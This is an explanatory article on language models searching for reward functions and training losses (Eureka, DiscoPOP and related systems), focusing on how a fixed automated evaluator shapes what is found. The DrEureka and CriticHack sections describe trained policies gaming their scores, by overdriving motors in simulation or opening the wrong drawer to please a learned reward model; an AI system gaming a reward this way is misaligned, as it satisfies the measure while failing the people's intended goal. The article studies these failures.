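# Automated evaluators as the fixed target when language models search for new objectives

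## How a language model searches for an objective, and what the evaluator does

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its internal numbers, often millions of them, to raise or lower some measured quantity. The formula for that quantity is the model's objective, usually a loss function or a reward function. A loss function compares the model's output with a known right answer and returns a number that training lowers. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for sorting images into classes, is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. A reward function is for tasks with no list of right answers, such as teaching a simulated robot to walk. It assigns a number to each situation and action, and training changes the robot's behaviour to increase the total over time. Training by reward is called reinforcement learning, and the rule it produces for choosing actions is called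 a policy.

People have mostly written these formulas by hand. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% rated their own rewards sub-optimal. The paper's system, Eureka, uses a large language model to write a reward function as computer code. A simulated robot trains on that reward, and an automatic test of the robot's performance is then used to judge the reward. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Holt and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar search for losses used to fine-tune language models, which produced DiscoPOP. In both cases people chose the test before the search began, and the search could not change it.

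### The search loop

Call the language model that writes the code the proposer, each piece of code a candidate, and the procedure that scores candidates without a person in the loop the evaluator. The search then runs like this:

```
archive = [starting program, with its score]
repeat for a set number of rounds:
    examples  = high-scoring candidates from archive
    candidate = proposer(task description, examples)
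    result    = run(candidate)       # discard it if it crashes
    score     = evaluator(result)
    add candidate and score to archive
return the highest-scoring candidate
```

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presents a six-line loop for a general-purpose coding system. It differs from the one described here mainly in detail (its proposer returns edits to an existing program). The language model doesn't need to learn while the loop runs. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor at Google DeepMind. FunSearch kept the model frozen, so any progress the search made was stored in the archive of scored programs.

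The score determines which earlier candidates the proposer gets as examples and which candidate the search returns at the end. Language models often write code that is broken or only looks correct, but this wastes little besides computing time, because candidates that score poorly are dropped. A fault that doesn't affect the score stays in the archive and may become part of an example for the next round.

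Eureka's successors have changed the other parts of the loop. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) compares five automated reward-search methods by how they pick past candidates and how they turn them into new ones. Eureka expands the best candidate from the previous batch, REvolve breeds new candidates from a changing population, and RF-Agent uses a search tree. They all use a score from outside the proposer to decide which candidates to build on.

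### Candidates that are solutions and candidates that are objectives

In FunSearch, and in most uses of AlphaEvolve, the candidate is the solution itself or a program that prints it. For example, a user who wants the largest graph with some property supplies a function that runs the candidate, checks that the graph has the property, and returns the graph's size. In Eureka and DiscoPOP, the candidate is an objective, such as a reward function. Running an objective on its own reveals very little about its quality, so the system first uses it to train a model, and the evaluator scores that model.

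One piece of notation covers both arrangements:

score = F(A(R))

Here R is the candidate, A is the procedure that turns it into something testable, and F is the evaluator. When R is a reward or a loss, A is a training run and A(R) is the trained policy or model. When R is a solution program, A executes it. The notation follows Ma and colleagues, who add a subscript for the simulated world used for training. Lu and colleagues write η for F, and Novikov and colleagues combine A and F in a single function, h.

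When R is an objective, each score requires a training run, which keeps the search small. Lu and colleagues evaluated about 100 losses, whereas FunSearch drew on the order of a million samples from its language model. F scores only the result of training, so two reward functions that produce equally good policies receive the same score, even if the code for one of them looks odd.

The candidate can also be part of the learning procedure. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve to rewrite algorithms for learning to play games against opponents, and scores each algorithm by how little an opponent could exploit the strategy it produces. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) evolves the update rules of three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. Strictly speaking, such a candidate belongs to A, but the dependence is the same because F still scores the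 result of training.

The discovered objective is the R that the search returns. It is distinct from the outer target, which is whatever F's score rewards, and from the intended goal, which is what the people who set up the search want. For a walking robot, the discovered objective might combine speed with an upright torso and low energy use, the outer target might be distance covered in a simulator, and the intended goal might be a machine that can walk across a building site. The search repeatedly revises R but keeps F fixed. The intended goal affects which R is selected only to the extent that F captures it.

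### Why anyone searches for R when F is already given

Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons why training directly on F goes badly, even though F defines success. Their example is a simulated humanoid whose task is to travel as far or as fast as possible. First, the learner has to find by chance a movement that improves F before it can learn anything from F, and with many joints to control that can take prohibitively long. Second, many ways of covering ground are undesirable, such as rolling or running with flailing arms.

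So practitioners add reward terms for factors such as energy use or torso angle, retrain, look at the result and adjust the weights. An automated search over R can do much of this work, but it may solve only one of the two difficulties that Faust and colleagues describe. It can find a reward that gets the humanoid moving, but if F measures only distance, it can't rule out rolling, because a policy that rolls quickly scores high whatever reward trained it. A practitioner watching the humanoid can reject rolling by applying a standard that F does not contain.

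Other evaluators are unsuitable as training signals for different reasons. On the 20 two-handed manipulation tasks in Eureka's experiments, F measures only success or failure, so a near miss scores the same as no attempt. Similarly, a tiny change to a network's weights usually leaves the number of correct classifications unchanged, so accuracy doesn't show which way to adjust the weights, whereas cross-entropy changes smoothly. F may also be slow. In DiscoPOP's benchmark, a fine-tuned model holds conversations and a second language model grades them, which would take far too long to repeat at every small step of training.

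### The reward design problem

The formal version of this idea came from a question about animals. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, start from the observation that reinforcement learning takes its rewards as given and leaves their source open. In nature the source is evolution, which selects for reproductive success, yet animals also find exploration and play rewarding. Singh, Lewis and Barto therefore separate the fitness function F, which assigns a number to an agent's whole life history, from the reward function that the agent learns from during that life. The optimal reward is the one that maximises expected fitness:

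R* = argmax over R of E[F(h)]

where h is the history that results when an agent learns from R in an environment drawn at random from some set. Ma and colleagues take over this reward design problem as the definition of Eureka's task, with the condition that the search can consult F only by submitting a policy and reading off its score.

The first experiment uses a 6 × 6 grid divided by barriers into four rooms. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, and the corners change from one life to the next. Eating removes hunger for one time step, and each step without hunger adds one to fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 at every step. The agent learns by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of how much future reward each action will bring. Singh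 and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. Each function assigns values between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

| State of the agent | Added to fitness | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry, thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The best reward penalises thirst, which F ignores. While the agent is hungry, the penalty is 0.04, the difference between the first two rows. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one had a positive thirst penalty, but only a narrow range of penalties did well. Some rewards kept the agent free of thirst much more of the time but led to lower fitness, because the agent then spent too little time eating.

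In the second experiment, food sits inside closed boxes and escapes unless the agent opens a box and eats on the next step. In one version, no food is available for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life, so its fitness stays at zero during that time whatever it does. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a smaller penalty for being hungry beside a half-open box (−0.01) than for being hungry in most other states (−0.05). An agent with this reward spent the first half of its life opening boxes and exploited the food as soon as it appeared. An agent with the best fitness-based reward could not start learning that boxes were worth opening until step 10,000.

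A later experiment by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, shows a wider gap. An agent looks for a worm at the end of one of three corridors and cannot see it without standing on it. Once eaten, the worm reappears at one of the other two ends. An agent that planned its moves with fitness, the outer target, as its reward ate about 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, far fewer than the 60.5 eaten by moving at random. The best reward yielded 408.7, and it put a weight of 0.989 on actions the agent had not taken recently and only 0.147 on eating. The agent rewarded for fitness gets stuck because its planning model wrongly assumes that the current observation contains everything relevant, and so keeps predicting food where food used to be. A reward for novelty gets the agent moving again by favouring actions it has not taken recently.

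If the set of permitted rewards includes fitness itself, the best reward in the set must do at least as well on F as fitness does. Whether it does better depends on the learner. Singh and colleagues note that a simple fitness-based reward would suffice given a long enough life, a stationary world and an algorithm certain to find the optimal policy. The discovered objective does better by compensating for limits in A, so a different learner may need a different R for the same F.

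This also separates the approach from reward shaping in the strict sense, where the designer adds extra rewards that speed up learning but leave the optimal policy unchanged. In the worm experiment, the policy that is optimal under fitness alone, given the agent's faulty model, gets stuck, so a useful reward has to change which policy is optimal.

The worlds are tiny, and the experimenters built them so that indirect behaviour would score better. For example, they chose the rate at which boxes close so that running between two boxes beats waiting at one. Some of the gain on the grids probably comes from a quirk of Q-learning. Negative rewards encourage exploration by making untried actions look better than tried ones, and rewards that are never negative lack this benefit. The sizes of the gains are therefore little guide to what would happen with robots or language models. But the experiments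 do establish that the best reward to train on can differ from the score used to judge the result, even when that score is exactly right.

### From templates to free-form code

Automated searches for objectives predate language models, but the earlier searches were confined to spaces that people had designed. *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (2018) searched over the weights of a robot's reward terms and kept the weights whose agent did best on the true task. Faust and colleagues extended the method to simulated bodies, and on the humanoid, with one of two learning algorithms, it beat tuning the algorithm's own settings by 489%. In *Improved Training Speed, Accuracy, and Data Utilization Through Loss Function Optimization* (2019), Gonzalez and Miikkulainen used a genetic algorithm to build losses from seven mathematical operations and four basic symbols, and scored each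 loss by the validation performance of a briefly trained network. One result, the Baikal loss, raised test accuracy on handwritten digits from 98.99% to 99.33%. A language model removes most of these limits on form. Eureka's proposer reads the simulator's source code and can change a constant, replace the shape of a term or invent a new one, and Lu and colleagues also do without a hand-designed space of losses. The range of possible objectives R is much wider than it was in 2019, but the evaluator F still scores the candidates as it did then.

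The result of a search depends heavily on F. Faust and colleagues ran the same kind of search on a simulated humanoid with two evaluators. The humanoid jumped and fell in a loop when they selected for the standard hand-built score, but rose steadily to just above a kneel when they selected for height reached. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a report on using AlphaEvolve in algebraic geometry, makes the general point that the system "optimizes whatever objective is measured by the harness", where the harness is the user's scoring code.

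People can rewrite F between runs. Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments and found that they refined their goals as results came in, although AlphaEvolve itself cannot modify the evaluation function. Some searches have no fitness function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) lists one for a racing agent. It still needs a way to choose between candidates, so a filter selects for training only those most consistent with earlier preferences. In searches that use F, the proposer may write almost any program as R, but F stays fixed until people change it. This leaves open which objectives such a search can find and for which goals anyone can write an F.

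## Reward functions written to raise a given task score: Eureka

In Eureka, the language model decides nearly everything about the reward function, but success is defined by a given task score, F, which the model does not choose. Ma and colleagues tested Eureka in 2023 on 29 simulated robot tasks from public benchmarks, using GPT-4 to propose the reward functions. Each task came with its own F.

### One run of the search

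A script first extracts the part of the simulator's source code that computes the robot's observations. This code shows GPT-4 which variables exist, such as the position of each fingertip. The prompt adds a short description of the task and general advice on writing rewards, but no sample reward for a similar robot. Each round then has four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently of one another. Some of them crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
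2. Eureka trains a policy on each program that runs, using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.
3. It measures F at regular points during training and picks the program whose policy scored highest.
4. GPT-4 receives that program with a report on its training, and writes the next 16.

For each task, Ma and colleagues made five runs of five rounds each, so the search could try up to 400 programs. GPT-4 receives only the latest winning program and its report, so information from an earlier round carries over only if it is still in the code.

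Ma and colleagues call the report "reward reflection". Every program must return its total reward and each component, and the report lists how each component and F changed during training. The prompt tells GPT-4 to rewrite the whole reward if success stays near zero, and to rescale, rewrite or drop any component that hardly changes, because the learner can't optimise it. From F alone, GPT-4 could tell that a reward had failed but not which part was at fault. When Ma and colleagues removed the component values from the report and left only F, the average score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%. The component values influence only what GPT-4 writes next, not which program wins the round.

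### What F measured

Nine of the tasks come from Isaac Gym, a robot simulator, and the form of F varies among them. The other 20 are the two-handed tasks, where F is success-or-failure except in PushBlock, which also gives half credit.

| Task | Instruction | F |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid (Isaac) | Run as fast as possible | Distance gained at each step |
| ShadowHand (Isaac) | Spin an object to a target orientation | Number of consecutive successes, each with a rotation error below 0.1 |
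| FrankaCabinet (Isaac) | Open the cabinet door | 1 if the opening exceeds 0.39, otherwise 0 |
| Kettle (two hands) | Pour water from a kettle into a bucket | 1 if the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket, otherwise 0 |

Some of these formulas leave out much of the task. For example, a policy passes the kettle task by bringing the spout close to the bucket. The simulation can use small balls in place of water, but F doesn't count how many land in the bucket.

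### One reward program and its edit

The ShadowHand task shows how a program changes between rounds. GPT-4's first program had a single term:

R = exp(−20d)

where d measures how far the object's orientation is from the target. The best policy trained on it reached 9.29 consecutive successes. The report showed the rotation term settling at around 0.3 while successes were still rising. GPT-4 judged the term adequate and added a second one:

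R = exp(−20d) − p, with p = exp(−10(ω − 5)) if ω > 5, and p = 0 otherwise

Here ω is the speed at which the object turns. GPT-4 described p as a penalty for large angular velocities that would encourage stable spinning. But above the threshold, the penalty shrinks as the object turns faster. It falls from close to 1 just above the threshold to 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 and less than 0.0001 at a speed of 6.

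The new program still scored 10.43. Eureka gives each candidate only one training run during the search, so part of the gain may be luck. But the mistaken penalty did not count against the program, because F scores only the trained policy.

Other edits worked as GPT-4 intended. On the Humanoid task, one program rewarded exp(speed) and exp(torso height), and the speed term rose above 200 while the height term stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 divided the speed by 5 inside the exponential, which reduces the term to about 3 at the same speeds, and added a penalty for energy use. The task score increased from 3.79 to 4.37.

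### New means to a given end

Ma and colleagues reported that Eureka's rewards beat the benchmarks' expert-written ones on 83% of the 29 tasks, with a mean normalised gain of 52%. These 24 tasks (all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the two-handed ones) include some on which Eureka only matched the experts. The researchers limited each task's normalised score to between 0 and 3, where 1 is the level of the expert reward, to keep a few extreme results from dominating the mean.

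The benchmarks' training settings had been tuned to suit the expert rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But its search also benefited from using the task score F hundreds of times per task. The final test used fresh training runs but the same F in the same simulator, so "better than expert" means scoring higher on F. In the kettle task, for example, GPT-4 revised the expert's reward once and success rose from 11% to 91%, meaning the spout reached the bucket far more often.

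Eureka's rewards were often unlike the experts'. Ma and colleagues computed both rewards for every step of a training run and measured the correlation between them. Most correlations were weak, they tended to be weaker on harder tasks, and a few were negative. One reward for FrankaCabinet had a correlation of −0.30 with the expert's, yet its gain over training directly on F was about 12 times the expert's gain. Its code contains two terms for bringing the gripper to the handle, each worth at most 1, and a third equal to exp(20 × opening). By the time the opening reaches 0.39, where F counts a success, the third term is worth more than 2,000, so the reward very strongly favors increasing the opening, which is the quantity F measures.

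The new result in Eureka was that the proposer found ways to reach a high F that experts had not used. One of its rewards helped a simulated hand learn to spin a pen rapidly, a task Ma and colleagues describe as previously out of reach for manual reward design. But people had specified the sequence of poses that made up a spin, just as the benchmarks had specified what counted as an open cabinet.

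### Written feedback when F falls short

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the task score F may not match human intent and may not exist for open-ended tasks. Eureka needs an F that people can easily define, and the paper gives "running in a stable gait" as an example of a goal that is hard to define.

To get around this, they taught the humanoid to run without F. GPT-4 wrote one reward per round, and a person watched the result and commented in plain words. The first policy moved in forward squat jumps. The person asked for running, and the second policy walked like a duck, with alternating legs and a very low torso. The third hopped on one foot. GPT-4's fourth reward discouraged hopping but omitted an earlier penalty for a low torso, which the person asked it to restore. That request was about the code rather than the behaviour, so at least one round relied on someone reading the program.

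Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students from outside the project two videos in random order, one of this humanoid and one of the best humanoid from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the one trained from written feedback, whose gait looked safer and more stable, although it ran somewhat slower. F measures speed on this task, so the ordinary search would have rejected the policy most viewers preferred. The study compared only one pair of videos, so it shows that F and human judgement can differ but not how often they do.

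### A simulator score and a real robot

F can also fail because it is measured in simulation rather than in the real world. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) point out in *DrEureka* that a policy can often raise its simulated score by overdriving the motors or moving unnaturally, and selection then favours reward programs without safety terms. Their system keeps the simulated F and adds a request for safe, smooth behaviour to the task description. It then tests how far each physical parameter of the simulator can vary before the policy fails. GPT-4 uses these limits to choose ranges for friction, mass and other properties, and the final training varies them within those ranges so that the policy can cope with real conditions that differ from the simulation.

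The test used a four-legged robot on a 5-metre track with a target speed of 2 metres per second. The policy from plain Eureka did not move forward. A human-designed configuration averaged 1.32 metres per second, while DrEureka's 16 configurations averaged 1.66 and the best reached 1.83. The reward written with the safety request reached 1.21 without varied physics. Plain Eureka also had no varied physics, so the rise from 0 to 1.21 probably came from the safety request in the prompt.

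In this case a human requirement was given to the proposer, and F stayed the same. This only weakly guaranteed that the requirement would be met, because a program that ignored it could still have scored highest on F. The simulator could not reliably show which of the 16 configurations would work best, so the team tried all of them on the robot. The same method trained the robot to balance on a yoga ball, whose bounce the simulator could not model faithfully. In the laboratory, the robot stayed on a real ball for an average of 15.4 seconds.

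### People as the evaluator

In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) object in principle to Eureka's reliance on F. They argue that people who could design a good fitness measure could arguably design a good reward just as easily. This argument is too strong for many of Eureka's tasks, where F is one line of code and a working reward is much harder to write. It is more convincing for driving, where people recognise good behaviour but struggle to put it into a formula.

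REvolve therefore computes fitness from human votes. In each of seven generations, GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions and the system trains a policy on each. Ten people then each compare 20 pairs of videos, choose the better video in each pair and tick boxes for what they liked or disliked. Elo, the rating system used in chess, turns the votes into scores for selection, and the ticked comments go back to GPT-4.

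Hazra and colleagues also ran REvolve and Eureka with a hand-written F in place of the votes. They then asked a new group of people to compare the best policies from every method, which gave these Elo ratings (all start at 1500):

| Source of the policy | Driving | Humanoid running | Hand opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve, human votes | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
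| REvolve, hand-written F | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human votes | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, hand-written F | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

The new group is a held-out evaluator for the searches that used F. Eureka with a hand-written F did only slightly better than the expert rewards, and both Eureka and REvolve did better with votes than with F on every task. REvolve with votes also scored higher on the hand-written F than REvolve did when it used F for selection. Hazra and colleagues suggest that people's comments gave GPT-4 more useful information than sparse automatic statistics did. They ran each search only twice, so small differences in the table mean little.

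Because votes are expensive, *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tried to use few of them. The system shows a person six videos per round and asks for the best and the worst, which gives 49 comparisons over five rounds. The main experiment used F in place of the person to pick the best and worst policies, without giving GPT-4 F's values. The results were close to Eureka's on the same nine Isaac tasks, for instance 12.04 against 10.86 on Ant and 25.03 against 25.25 on AllegroHand. So the proposer can do well when it is told only which policies are best and worst according to F.

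Real volunteers did slightly worse than the simulated ones on most of the five tasks they tried. Yu and colleagues left out a robot dog task because viewers could not tell from a video whether the dog was following its random speed commands. The task score F measures this easily, so replacing F with human judgment can lose information as well as add it.

The volunteers were more useful on a task with no F, making a humanoid jump like a person. The most common result was a "leg-lift jump", in which the humanoid raises one leg and pushes off with the other. A simple test of height would probably have selected this jump, because the humanoid leaves the ground. In the first round, the volunteer instead chose a humanoid for its promise. It seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never left the ground, so a test of height would have scored it as a failure. Later rounds built on this movement,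 and 17 of 20 other people preferred the final jump to the best one produced without feedback.

A person can also share the evaluation with a model. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) instructed their system to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, compared the trained drivers in pairs, and a person commented on the winner of each round. All ten searches ended with a driver that stayed within limits on collisions and time off the track, compared with three of ten when a language model wrote the comments. Three of the ten drivers trained with human comments placed higher on average than GT Sophy, a champion-level agent whose reward experts had refined by hand. The team still had to write a formula to measure these results. They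 set the limits from the worst values among five GT Sophy agents and ranked any driver that exceeded them last.

Other systems still use an evaluator, but people no longer choose it directly. *PROF* (2025) ranks reward programs by how often they score expert demonstrations above other recorded behaviour, so it needs no new trials. The system in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) has a language model write the evaluation measures from the task description, and it found better policies than Eureka.

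### Learned success detectors

Many robot researchers now train a model to recognise success from camera images. *Large Reward Models* (2026), for example, describes separate models for ranking moments in a task, estimating progress and detecting completion. Researchers often train the policy directly on a model's score, which then serves as both the reward R and the task score F.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, measured what a policy learns from this kind of score. A simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Training on a reward model called Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate at which the arm opened the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own completion signal raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, within the margin of error. On a physical arm, wrong-drawer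 failures made up 8.3% of trials before this training, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the completion signal.

Robometer would have passed the usual checks. It scored a successful attempt higher than a failed one about 85% of the time, and success rose during training. But in most failures the robot hardly moves anything, so they are easy to score low. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, the successful attempt scored higher only about 54% of the time. Training shifts a policy towards whatever scores higher than its usual attempts, and opening either drawer did. Luo and colleagues fixed this by re-rendering the images with every object the instruction doesn't mention back in its starting place, then scoring them again. This removed the increase in wrong-drawer failures and kept the gain in success.

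*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) introduces a benchmark for models that can reward the same robot movement differently when someone paraphrases the instruction. *RoboReward* (2026) finds that vision-language models are much worse at rewarding robot performance than at rewarding text or images. A learned detector covers goals that nobody has written a formula for, but its errors become part of the outer target.

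### Coding agents and the rest of the training procedure

The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) credits Eureka with establishing the basic loop of writing a reward and revising it from training results. The original formulation is still used outside robotics. For example, *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) keeps F fixed and computes it from simulated network performance.

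In robotics, the proposer can now change much more than the reward. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes coding agents that revise the whole training procedure, so the proposer controls A as well as R. One of them, RoboCoach, averaged a success rate of 0.68 on four real-robot tasks, against 0.51 for reference policies prepared with matched budgets. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) describes ENPIRE, in which agents reset a real scene, run a policy, verify the outcome and refine the policy. ENPIRE reached 99% success on dexterous tasks such as organising a box of pins.

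The added freedom makes the final test more important, because more can go wrong before it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes an experiment in which the coding agent Claude Code wrote complete training environments for simulated robots. On three of the five tasks, its code ran without error in nine of ten attempts, but none of those runs produced a successful policy.

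## Training losses chosen by a benchmark score: DiscoPOP

Lu and colleagues ran a search much like Eureka's for losses that improve a chatbot's answers, with GPT-4 writing the losses. Nothing in a chatbot's answer can be measured the way a physics simulator measures how far a robot has run or how wide a cabinet stands open. So for each loss, F was the average grade that GPT-4 gave to the answers of a model trained with it.

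### Learning from pairs of answers

A language model trained only to predict text usually needs further training before it answers in ways people like. Preference optimisation does this using examples that each contain a prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer a rater preferred. Training should make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, without changing the model so much that it loses its other abilities.

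In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model r on the pairs, assuming that a rater prefers answer w to answer l with probability σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). They then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a penalty, scaled by a constant β, for drifting from the starting model. Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, call this approach superior and the industry standard, but also more expensive and harder to implement than its rivals.

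The best-known rival is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The problem in the second stage has a known solution, in which the ideal model gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. Solving that equation for r gives the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities. When one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's, the rescaling cancels and the difference is βρ, where

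ρ = log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l))

Here p is the probability under the model being trained, and p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The two models are identical at the start, so ρ is zero for every pair. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, ρ is about 1.39.

A loss for preference optimisation can then be any function f applied to x = βρ. Three published methods differ only in this choice:

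- DPO uses f(x) = log(1 + e^(−x)), the logistic loss, which keeps falling as x grows.
- SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses f(x) = max(0, 1 − x), which stops pushing once x reaches 1.
- IPO uses f(x) = (x − 1)², which is lowest at exactly 1 and penalises overshooting.

Since x depends only on a difference, it can rise while both answers become less likely, if the rejected one falls faster. Alfano and colleagues describe a related, known weakness of DPO, in which probability shifts from the answers in the dataset towards answers no rater has seen.

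### The search

Lu and colleagues first tried their method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. GPT-4 proposed losses for an image classifier, and F was the classifier's validation accuracy after five passes through the data. GPT-4 began with a softened version of cross-entropy, then tried a squared error, and then combined the two, which raised accuracy again. The discovered losses beat cross-entropy, and the best three also worked with other network designs and in runs of 100 passes. When the researchers withheld the scores, GPT-4 did worse and could not refine its ideas.

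For the main search, GPT-4's prompt contained the code and scores of four existing losses (DPO, SLiC, IPO and one called KTO). The prompt also gave β as 0.05 and encouraged GPT-4 to be creative and draw on the literature. GPT-4 replied with its reasoning, a name for the new loss and the code. If the code crashed or returned output of the wrong shape in automatic checks, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again.

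Each valid loss was then used to train a 7-billion-parameter model for two passes through a set of preference pairs, which took about 30 minutes on eight GPUs. The trained model answered the 80 multi-turn questions of MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended conversation, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 0 to 10. The proposer, also GPT-4, received only the average score, whereas Eureka's proposer received a report on every component of its reward.

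A published log of one run shows how GPT-4 responded to the scores. When the sum of the DPO and SLiC losses scored 7.738, GPT-4 wrote that it had slightly outperformed the DPO baseline, which had scored 7.888. In a later attempt, GPT-4 weighted the examples in each batch by their position, reasoning that those further along reflected more recent decisions by the model. The model processes a whole batch together, so position has nothing to do with recency. That loss scored 7.872. GPT-4 took the score as encouragement and wrote a variant that halves the weight of any pair with a negative ρ. The variant, which Lu and colleagues call PADLL, scored 7.941 and became one of the search's most successful losses. As with the mistaken spin penalty in Eureka, the code was scored without regard to the faulty reasoning behind it.

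### The DiscoPOP formula

The loss that Lu and colleagues named DiscoPOP (for "discovered preference optimization") blends DPO's logistic loss with an exponential one:

f(x) = (1 − s) · log(1 + e^(−x)) + s · e^(−x), where s = σ(x/τ) and τ = 0.05

The weight s moves from 0 to 1 as x increases, so the loss changes from almost exactly DPO's when x is well below zero to almost purely exponential when x is well above it. Most of the change happens close to zero because τ is small.

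| x = βρ | DPO | SLiC | IPO | DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.744 | 1.1 | 1.21 | 0.787 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.847 |
| 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.874 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.368 |

The three older losses fall from each row to the next, so favouring the preferred answer more always lowers them. DiscoPOP's loss rises between −0.1 and 0.1 because its weight shifts from the logistic curve to the exponential one, which is higher everywhere (1 against 0.693 at zero). Near zero, this shift raises the loss faster than the fall of the two curves lowers it.

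This produces a local minimum at x ≈ −0.119 and a local maximum at x ≈ 0.072. Lu and colleagues report these points as −2.37 and 1.44, the corresponding values of ρ when β is 0.05. Between the two points, lowering the loss makes the preferred answer less likely relative to the rejected one. Every pair starts in this range, at ρ = 0. If the preferred answer's probability doubles and the rejected answer's halves, the pair reaches ρ ≈ 1.39, which is still just inside the range.

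Training works anyway, probably because ρ adds up small changes over every word of both answers in a pair. An update made for one pair can easily move another pair's ρ by more than the width of the dip, and outside the dip the slope has the usual sign. In a later test on film reviews, only 1.35% of the training pairs lay between the two turning points.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the dip is useful because it catches pairs with unreliable labels. A separate reward model's scores for the two answers differed by an average of 0.98 in the trapped pairs and 3.90 in all other pairs. But two nearly equal answers are hard for any loss to separate, so these pairs might stay close to zero under DPO as well. The comparison doesn't establish that the dip improves the model.

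A person designing a loss by hand would probably have removed the dip as an error. The search kept it because the trained model scored 7.916. A different evaluator might have rejected the loss. Lu and colleagues also measured how often the trained models ranked the preferred answer above the rejected one, and DiscoPOP was the least accurate of the four losses they plotted, behind DPO, SLiC and PADLL.

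### How the rankings changed on other tests

Lu and colleagues tested seven high-scoring losses from the search on tasks the search had not used. In one, AlpacaEval 2.0, a model carries out single instructions, and a version of GPT-4 compares each answer with one from a reference model. A length-controlled version of the benchmark corrects for GPT-4's tendency to favour longer answers. For the summarisation test, the researchers trained models on about 8,000 examples from Reddit, and GPT-4 compared their summaries of 694 posts with summaries that people had preferred.

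| Loss | MT-Bench (search score) | AlpacaEval wins against GPT-4 (%) | The same, length-controlled (%) | Summary wins against human choices (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 11.23 | 12.81 | 88.27 |
| SLiC | 7.881 | 10.67 | 13.16 | 83.02 |
| KTO | 7.603 | 12.57 | 13.58 | 85.34 |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.68 | 11.41 | 84.71 |
| AQL | 7.953 | 11.11 | 13.63 | 81.87 |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.07 | 14.89 | 88.54 |
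| AQFL | 7.931 | 13.63 | 15.55 | 85.03 |
| CELL | 7.925 | 10.27 | 12.26 | 86.33 |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.21 | 14.78 | 87.63 |
| PFL | 7.900 | 8.15 | 10.67 | 79.84 |

The last seven rows are the discovered losses. All of them beat DPO on MT-Bench, but only three beat it in the plain AlpacaEval comparison, and only PADLL beat it on summaries. DBAQL scored highest in the search but lower than DPO on every other test in the table. KTO had by far the lowest MT-Bench score but beat DPO on AlpacaEval.

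The search scores were too close together to support a ranking. The seven discovered losses scored between 7.900 and 7.978, a range of 0.078. Two models trained with the same DPO loss, one by Lu and colleagues and one published by Hugging Face, differed by the same amount. DiscoPOP's lead over DPO was only 0.028. With about 100 candidates and scores this noisy, some of the top losses probably scored well by chance.

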